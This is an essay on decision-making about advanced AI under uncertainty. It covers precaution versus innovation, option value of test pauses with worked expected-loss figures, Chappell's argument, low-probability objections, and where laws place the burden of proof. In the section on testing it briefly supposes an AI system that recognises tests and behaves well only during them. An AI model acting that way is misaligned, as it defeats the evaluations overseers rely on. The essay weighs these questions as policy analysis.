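The standard objection to the strong principle is that it also forbids the precaution. Banning superintelligence might leave humanity without the means to stop some future pandemic, and nobody can prove that it won't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises similar problems for maximin in *‘We simply do not know’*, a 2024 paper on Knightian uncertainty. Eliminating the worst case may be expensive, eliminate possible "miracles", and create new uncertain risks.

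Defenders usually repair the principle in one of two ways. The first is to require proportionality, so that a precaution is no more burdensome than the danger warrants. This is sensible, but it requires the same estimates as the table of losses. The second is to prefer choices that people can undo. A government can end a pause next month, but it may never be able to recall a superintelligence. This only partly breaks the symmetry in the objection, because a pause can also cause permanent losses if people die waiting for a treatment or a country falls behind a rival and can't catch up.

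Some opponents of precaution appeal to the innovation principle, under which regulators should consider how their rules will affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025) writes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that different interest groups promote the two principles in debates about AI. A regulator could follow both by counting the losses from acting and from not acting, but neither principle provides estimates of those losses.

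### Waiting in order to learn

Delay has an extra benefit if people learn something during it, because it keeps the choice open until they have better information. Economists call this benefit option value.

Go back to the original losses and suppose the danger is 1%, which is below the threshold for delay. Proceeding has an expected loss of 10, and a full delay has one of about 22. Now add a third option, a short pause for testing that costs 2. If the tests find that AI is dangerous, the government goes on to a full delay, and otherwise it proceeds. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous systems and never raise a false alarm, the expected loss is

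$$2 + 0.01 \times (0.9 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 1000) = 4.8.$$

Testing first is better than either of the other options. But if the tests catch only 10% of dangerous systems, the expected loss is 11.2, and the government would do better to skip them. The tests have to catch at least 25% to be worth the pause. A system that recognises tests and behaves well during them would therefore remove much of the benefit of waiting.

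Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a related method, robust decision-making, for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts try each policy in many possible futures and look for one that works tolerably well in nearly all of them. They then examine the futures where it fails and try to improve it. The small example below assumes that the loss from testing is a tenth of the loss from a needless full delay.

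| | AI is dangerous | Benign, delay is cheap | Benign, delay is costly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 200 | 20 | 900 |
| Test first, catching 90% | 282 | 2 | 90 |
| Test first, catching 10% | 922 | 2 | 90 |

If people decide that they can tolerate a loss of up to 500, only good tests keep the loss within that limit in every column. But a sceptic who is sure that the danger is 1% and that delay causes large losses would expect to lose about 92 by testing and only 10 by proceeding. Testing because it is robust therefore appeals to people who don't trust the 1% estimate.

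### How small a risk is worth acting on?

The philosopher Richard Chappell tried to find the weakest premises that would still justify precaution. In *The basic argument for AI safety*, published in January 2026, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, with at least a 1% chance of it within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
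3. Even without sudden jumps in ability, people could gradually lose power to AI systems.
4. People shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures, but leaves open what those measures should be. He wants people who dismiss the risk to say which premise they reject, because he often can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think everyone should ignore it anyway.

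One commenter rejected several. He thought superintelligence was very unlikely soon. He also argued that companies, universities and governments already pay for a lot of safety research, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. The existing funding is a reason to spend the next dollar elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the existing research is a mistake. The last objection is more damaging, because research has no option value if nobody can learn from it. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. The incidents of July 2026 suggest that people can learn something from present systems, but the two sides dispute how much of it will apply to a superintelligence.

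Another commenter supported Chappell with a rough estimate. A 25% chance of human-level AI within a hundred years, spread evenly, is 2.5% per decade. The commenter divided that by five for the next decade and still thought the resulting 0.5% worth worrying about.

Premise 2 gives no probability, but the case for testing depends on one. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving soon and a 10% chance of destroying humanity if it does, for a combined risk of 0.1%. With the original losses, proceeding is better than using even the good tests, because proceeding has an expected loss of 1 and testing has one of about 2.3. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000,000, testing is clearly better. Chappell's argument therefore relies on combining a small probability with enormous stakes, which worries some critics.

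In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it reasonable to bet on God. But anyone can invent a small chance of something enormous. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay on the blog From the New World, raises this objection against people who think they must give an unprecedented catastrophe a probability of at least 1% or so. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. According to the essay, probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1 in this way, and past scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns long before reaching anything like superintelligence.

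The essay is right that there's no general floor of 1%, because two hundred incompatible stories about how the world ends can't each have a 1% chance. But the coin example works only if the coins are fair. If there is one chance in a thousand that the coins are two-headed, the chance of 40 heads is about 0.1%, roughly a billion times higher than for fair coins. Someone who puts AI risk at one in a trillion has to be equally sure of the model behind that figure.

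The comparison with Pascal also doesn't fit most people in this debate. Homeowners insure against fire although the annual chance of one is well below 1%, and nobody accuses them of Pascalian reasoning. A 0.1% risk from AI is in the same range. The charge has more force against someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion and still wants to restrict AI, because there are equally small chances that the restriction itself leads to disaster.

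### What restrictions could cost

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent just 1% of those deaths, each year of needless delay would mean 600,000 preventable deaths. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a sceptic might put the loss from needless delay closer to 900 than to 20. These losses are easy to overlook. A drug regulator who approves a harmful drug will hear from the victims, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug may never know it existed.

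Restrictions also give power to whoever enforces them. To stop everyone from building superintelligence, governments would have to watch data centres and advanced chips around the world, and a licensing system could leave a few approved companies in charge of the most capable AI. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main objections to keeping powerful AI in few hands is that concentrating power reduces competition and creates single points of failure, so that one leak or one bad decision does more damage. However, leaving AI companies alone could also concentrate power, since the company that first built a superintelligence might become more powerful than any regulator.

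Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as an alternative. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, require developers to be more open, protect whistleblowers and independent researchers, and collect reports of AI failures. They also want defenders, such as people who maintain important software, to adopt AI quickly, and they favour competition, including openly released models. Most of these policies would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, which is a large part of their appeal when people can't agree on what is coming.

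Resilience helps much less against a loss that nobody survives or can reverse. It can make such a loss less likely, for instance if early failures lead people to fix problems, but people can't learn this way if they cannot recover from the first serious failure. Openly released models are a particular problem because nobody can recall them.

Critics have also asked whether people who warn about AI act as though they believe their warnings. In May 2023 many AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, an essay from the same year, replied that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. The essay suggested that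 most signatories thought the danger was some way off, in which case more urgent harms should get more weight. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who claims that catastrophe is imminent, but a person who expects danger in ten years can consistently want precautions now, because regulators and safety researchers need time. Price sees no need to choose between present and future harms, since the same institutions will have to deal with both.

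### Where institutions put the burden

The clearest way to see where an arrangement puts the burden of proof is to ask what happens if nobody proves anything.

| Arrangement | Who has to show what | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Those who want to build it: broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | The ban stays |
| OpenAI's proposal, September 2026 | Developers: a safety case | Frontier training doesn't continue |
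| New York City's law on hiring software | Employers: a recent independent audit for bias | Employers can't use the software |
| Drug approval | The manufacturer: evidence that the drug is safe and effective | The drug stays off the market |
| Ordinary product liability | The injured person: a defect that caused harm | The seller carries on and pays nothing |

The superintelligence statement organised by the Future of Life Institute sets the most demanding conditions. A broad consensus on safety would have to include many people who now disagree, and in the 2023 study eight weeks of argument hardly changed either camp's views. The ban would last as long as the dispute does. This is a coherent choice for someone who thinks a needless ban would do far less harm than a catastrophe.

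A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's proposal requires less than consensus, but the burden of proof depends greatly on who judges the safety case, and it is light if the developer does.

Anthropic moved in the other direction. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles the earlier example of a country that delays alone. A pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on, but no company will pause if they all reason this way.

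Most existing laws require less than proof of safety. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. Audit requirements like New York City's do put the burden on the user before deployment, but they cover discrimination, which auditors can measure in past decisions. Nobody has a comparable set of past cases for loss of control.

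President Trump has put the burden on those who want restrictions. According to Axios, he rejected AI guardrails in September 2026 and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

#### Drug approval and product liability

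People who want AI developers to prove safety often cite drug regulation. Since 1938, American law has required manufacturers to show that new drugs are safe before selling them. The law was passed after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Approval works fairly well because the patients in a trial resemble the patients who will take the drug, and because the drug acts the same whether or not anyone is watching.

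*Regulating AI*, an interview with the researcher Bronwyn Howell for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a related objection. By the time a medicine reaches patients, testing has given its makers some idea of which doses are safe. Nobody knows what some AI systems can do, or which harms to guard against, so precautionary rules may block useful applications. The difference is real, but a concerned person can see it as a reason for precaution, because a company that couldn't say what its drug did would not get approval.

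Under ordinary product liability, companies can sell first, and courts make them pay if a defect hurts someone. This has advantages where companies understand their products better than regulators do, because it lets them choose the precautions and penalizes them for choosing badly. It works less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth \$1 trillion considers a release with a 1% chance of causing \$100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is \$1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most \$10 billion. It will go ahead if it expects to earn more than that.

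Insurance could help with part of this gap. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* argues that since nobody can know the outcomes in advance, insurance for harms is better than rules that presume such knowledge. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, or even for a large cyberattack. It can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim, or for a permanent loss of human control, because money wouldn't restore it. A government could leave most AI products to liability and insurance and require approval only for systems that might cause harm on that scale. Developers and regulators would first need tests that can identify those systems.
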